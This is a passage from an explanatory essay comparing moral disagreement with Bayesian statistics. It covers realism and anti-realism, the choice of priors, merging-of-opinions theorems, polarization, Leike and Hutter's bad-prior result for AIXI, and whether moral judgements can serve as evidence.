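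Moral realists think these questions have correct answers, whatever anybody believes. On their view, if the two doctors are asking the same question about the same pain, at least one of them is wrong. Realists can follow Ross and treat considered moral judgements as evidence that, like observations, may be mistaken. They can add that observations in physics depend on theory too. Poincaré found that he couldn't define mass without assuming some of the laws he wanted to test.

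The philosopher Gilbert Harman challenged the comparison in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of why she sees the trail includes the fact that a proton went by. If you see some children set fire to a cat, you may judge that the act is wrong. Harman argued that your upbringing and your feelings about animals can explain this judgement without assuming that the act is wrong, so the judgement isn't evidence of a moral fact in the way that the trail is evidence of a proton.

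Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts do explain some of what we observe. We believe Hitler was morally depraved because of what he did, and he did it partly because he was depraved. A less depraved man wouldn't have done the same. An anti-realist can answer that Hitler's hatred and ambition explain his actions, whether or not we call those traits depraved. But Sturgeon can say that depravity consists of traits like these. Similarly, the temperature of a gas consists of the motion of its molecules, and we still think temperature explains why a thermometer rises.

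Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but they disagree about what follows. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make moral judgements claim to describe objective values, and that there are no such values. If he is right, and the doctor means "w is 2" as a claim about objective value, then it is false, and so is the same claim with any other number. Expressivists think that moral judgements mainly express attitudes, such as approval or a commitment to act in a certain way. On this view, when the doctor says that w is 2, she commits herself to trading pain against life at that rate.

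Even on the expressivist view, her commitment has content, because she can't keep it and also recommend the painkiller. But she has no counterpart of the clock. She can check her commitment against the medical facts and her other attitudes, but a colleague who says 3 might pass the same checks. Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn would still let her call him mistaken, because she would be expressing her own attitude to his choice. When two laboratories disagree about G, by contrast, physicists expect a better experiment to show which one was wrong.

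An anti-realist might borrow Poincaré's slogan and say that w is a convention but isn't arbitrary. Poincaré's reason was that experiments had led physicists to their conventions. The doctor's reasons would be what she and her patients care about, which could give her good reason to choose 2 without giving her colleague any reason to do the same.

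## Prior probabilities in Bayesian statistics

Critics also accuse Bayesian statistics of demanding only consistency. Bayesians represent beliefs by probabilities, which they call credences, so someone who is 80 per cent sure of rain has a credence of 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most Bayesians accept. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and people must revise them by conditionalization. When you learn E, your new credence in a hypothesis H should be

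P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

where the right-hand side uses your old credences. The credences you start with are your prior, and subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is coherent.

Bayesian rules exclude some combinations of credences even when the choice of prior is otherwise unrestricted. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. Together the tickets would cost her $105 and return exactly $100. The rules also restrict how someone can respond to evidence. Suppose she gives Einstein's theory of gravity a credence of 0.1, knows that it implies that starlight bends near the Sun, and gives the bending a credence of 0.2. If astronomers observe the bending, she must raise her credence in the theory to 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. She can't treat every possible result as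 support for the theory, because her present credence must be a weighted average of the credences she would have after each result.

In many other cases, though, the direction of the change depends on the prior. Suppose we visit an island and see 100 different ravens, all black. Most people would become more confident that the next one will be black. But someone who was certain that exactly 150 of the island's 200 ravens are black would lower her credence from 0.75 to 0.5, because only 50 of the remaining 100 are black. Both reactions are coherent, so critics object that a Bayesian can reach any conclusion by starting from a suitable prior.

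### Estimating a success rate

Carol and Dan want to know how often a new treatment works. Each has a prior of a common type called a Beta distribution, which gives a success rate of p a density proportional to p^(a−1)(1−p)^(b−1). The probability of k successes in n trials is proportional to p^k(1−p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, whose average is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

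The prior therefore has the same effect as a + b earlier trials with a successes. Carol starts with Beta(1, 1), which gives all rates equal weight, and Dan starts with the more optimistic Beta(20, 5).

| Results so far | Carol's estimate | Dan's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 successes in 10 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 30 in 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 in 10,000 | 0.300 | 0.301 |

Someone who wants an estimate of 0.9 after 30 successes in 100 trials can get it from a Beta(690, 10) prior, because 720 ÷ 800 = 0.9. Other priors would give her any other estimate strictly between 0 and 1. But if she keeps Beta(690, 10), her estimate after 3,000 successes in 10,000 trials is only 0.34. To get back to 0.9 she would have to change her prior after seeing the data, which the rules don't allow. No single prior leads to every conclusion, just as no single utility function fits every moral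 view.

### Merging of opinions

Carol and Dan's near-agreement illustrates a more general result. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who see the same growing body of evidence, which eventually settles every question that interests them. Let P and Q be their initial credences, and let dₙ be the largest difference between their credences in any event after n observations. If P assigns zero to every event that Q does, then P assigns probability 1 to dₙ shrinking to zero. So if P and Q assign zero to exactly the same events, both people expect their opinions to merge.

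QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates a sceptic with a Beta(1, 8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8, 1) prior. After they watch 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about 0.01, but dₙ is still 0.23. For example, they can agree closely about the next toss while disagreeing more about whether the long-run share of heads will exceed 65 per cent.

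The theorem doesn't cover this coin, because it allows exceptions that have probability zero. Both people spread their credence over a continuous range of rates, so each gives zero probability to the rate being exactly 0.65. Their opinions still merge, but QuantEcon explains that this follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem instead. The philosopher John Earman complained that "almost surely", the phrase mathematicians use for results that allow such exceptions, can be a rug "under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

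### Small samples and zero priors

People often have to decide before their opinions have merged. After ten patients, Dan's estimate is still about twice Carol's, and Blackwell and Dubins put no limit on how long merging may take.

Shared evidence can even push people apart. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, imagine two polling experts before an election with two candidates from each party. Their credences that each candidate will win are:

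| | Party A, first candidate | Party A, second candidate | Party B, first candidate | Party B, second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Expert 2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

The experts then learn that the first candidate in each party has won the primary. Expert 1's credence in a victory for party A falls from 5/12 to 1/3, because she thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate. Expert 2's credence rises from 7/12 to 2/3, and neither expert has made a mistake.

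A prior of zero causes permanent disagreement. If P(H) is zero, so is P(H and E), and no evidence E can raise P(H). If one person is certain that a coin's rate of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, their forecasts will differ by 0.45 however often they toss it. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving a little credence even to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise astronauts returning with samples couldn't change your mind. But nobody can follow this advice completely if probabilities are real numbers, because anyone who spreads her credence evenly over all possible rates gives zero to each exact rate.

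Defenders of merging might require people not to rule out anything that others consider possible. Nielsen and Stewart reply that rationality doesn't require this, partly because it is unclear whose prior everyone else's should match. They also think the condition assumes a lot of initial agreement. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for merging, so its defenders can't simply drop it.

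The usual proofs also assume countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti rejected this assumption, using the example of a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number. Each ticket must have probability zero, so the probabilities add up to zero, yet some ticket is certain to win. Mathematicians are still working out which guarantees hold without the assumption. Nielsen's 2021 theorem gave the exact conditions for a strong form of convergence to the truth. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) refuted it with a prior that meets the conditions but converges only in a weaker sense.

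### An agent that never tries anything else

What people observe also depends on what they do. A doctor who is sure a treatment is useless won't prescribe it, so she won't see the results that could prove her wrong.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves an extreme version of this for AIXI, a theoretical learning agent that Hutter designed. AIXI receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Its prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce, so the result doesn't rely on prior probabilities of zero. Environments with shorter programs get more probability, but which programs are short depends on the programming language (strictly, on the choice of a universal Turing machine).

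For any policy that a computer could follow, we can choose the language so that AIXI gives a very high probability to a punishing environment. This environment behaves like an ordinary one while AIXI follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after any other action. As long as AIXI follows the policy, both kinds of environment produce the same observations, so nothing it sees makes the punishing one less likely. If the punishing environment is 100 times as probable as all the ordinary ones together, any other action has an expected value of at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI will therefore stick to the policy as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. If its task is to predict zeros and ones, it could keep getting a third of them right when random guessing would get half.

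AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it fails because it never finds out what would happen if it acted differently. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can help, for example by picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its credence and acting on it for a while. But Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee good long-run results may require an agent to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

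They also show that every policy meets one proposed standard for such agents, Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is true of every policy because, wherever another policy would act differently, some environment rewards the original policy's action forever and punishes the other's.

### Choosing a prior on principle

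Objective Bayesians want to narrow the choice of priors. Many of them accept the principle of indifference, that we should give two possibilities equal credence if our evidence doesn't favour either. This works well for a die. But suppose all we know about a square is that its sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. If we treat all lengths alike, the probability that a side is shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/3. If we treat all areas from 1 to 16 square centimetres alike, the probability of the same event, an area of less than 4, is 3/15, or 1/5.

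Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for a prior that doesn't depend on such choices. If we treat each doubling of the length as equally likely, the answer is 1/2, and using the area gives the same answer. The philosopher Roger White instead defends the principle by arguing that our evidence can't be neutral about both lengths and areas, so at least one of the judgements we applied the principle to was wrong. He may be right, but we still need a way to tell which judgement was wrong.

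The same difficulty affects practical statistics. Suppose a researcher has 20 possible causes of a disease and doesn't know which of them matter. If she gives all 1,048,576 combinations equal credence, she is almost certain that more than two matter, since only 211 combinations contain two or fewer. If she gives equal credence to each possible *number* of causes, from 0 to 20, the probability of two or fewer is 1/7. *Objective Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (2026) compares eight priors for problems like this but recommends none of them for general use, and none has all the properties it lists as desirable.

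Statisticians have also proposed formal rules for choosing a prior, each with a different aim. Maximum-entropy priors are as uncertain as possible before the data arrive, while reference priors let the data contribute as much information as possible. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) proposes to minimize the information from the prior and the data together. Following one of these rules limits a person's choice of prior, but she still chooses which rule to follow.

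Another approach is to allow only priors that would eventually lead to the truth, whatever the truth is. Rudolf Carnap worried that this doesn't restrict what people believe in the short run. Carol's and Dan's priors both meet this requirement, and so does Beta(690, 10). Supporters can add other requirements, but then they have to defend those too.

Subjective Bayesians can instead admit that their rules require only coherence and deny that this is a fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them compare the rules to deductive logic, which determines what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds that other statistical methods have prior assumptions too, built into the form of their models.

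### Correcting beliefs and correcting values

After seeing results from 10,000 patients, Carol and Dan agree that the treatment works 30 per cent of the time. Suppose a success adds 10 good days to a patient's life, and every treated patient suffers a day of severe pain. Before counting the pain, the expected gain is 3 good days. Carol thinks a day of severe pain cancels out 2 good days, so she recommends the treatment. Dan thinks it cancels out 4, so he doesn't. Data from another 10,000 patients would improve their estimates of the success rate, but wouldn't give either of them a reason to change how they weigh pain against good days.

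Experience can change people's values. Dan, for example, might go through severe pain and find it less bad than he had feared. But conditionalization is a rule for revising credences, not utilities, and Blackwell and Dubins's theorem has no counterpart showing that people who share enough experiences will come to value the same things.

Perhaps moral judgements about particular cases could be evidence about values, as trials are evidence about success rates. Suppose we treat moral theories as hypotheses that might be true. Carol has a credence of 0.9 in Bentham's theory and 0.1 in a theory that includes rights, and Dan has the reverse. Both believe that careful judgements agree with the true theory 80 per cent of the time. They consider five cases in which the theories conflict, such as the surgeon who kills one patient to save five, and each time they judge that rights come first. Each judgement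 is four times as likely if the rights theory is true as if Bentham's is, so the five together multiply the odds in favour of the rights theory by 4⁵ = 1,024. Carol and Dan now both have a credence above 0.99 in the rights theory.

The calculation depends heavily on the figure of 80 per cent. If a treatment works 30 per cent of the time, the next patient has a 30 per cent chance of success, but Bentham's theory does not imply any such probability for how people will judge the surgeon. Carol might think, as Harman suggested, that her upbringing would have led her to condemn him whichever theory was true, in which case the judgements should leave her credence in Bentham's theory at 0.9. Or she might think that all five judgements come from a single feeling about killing, and count them as one piece of evidence. Her credence would then fall only to 9/13, or about 0.69.

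Carol and Dan also need the same evidence, but people often judge the same case differently. A Bayesian keeps whatever she has learned as evidence, whereas in reflective equilibrium people may discard a judgement that conflicts with a theory they find convincing. Two people could therefore discuss the same cases and end up with different evidence.

We would have less reason to treat moral judgements as data if they changed with the wording of a case or the order in which people hear the cases. The same would be true if careful people who know the same facts disagreed more as they considered more cases, although the polling experts show that a few such results wouldn't be decisive. Agreement would be only weak support if everyone had a similar upbringing, and stronger if they came from very different cultures.

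A utilitarian who dismisses every judgement against her theory as a product of upbringing probably relies on moral judgements that her own upbringing may explain just as well, such as the judgement that suffering is bad whoever suffers it.
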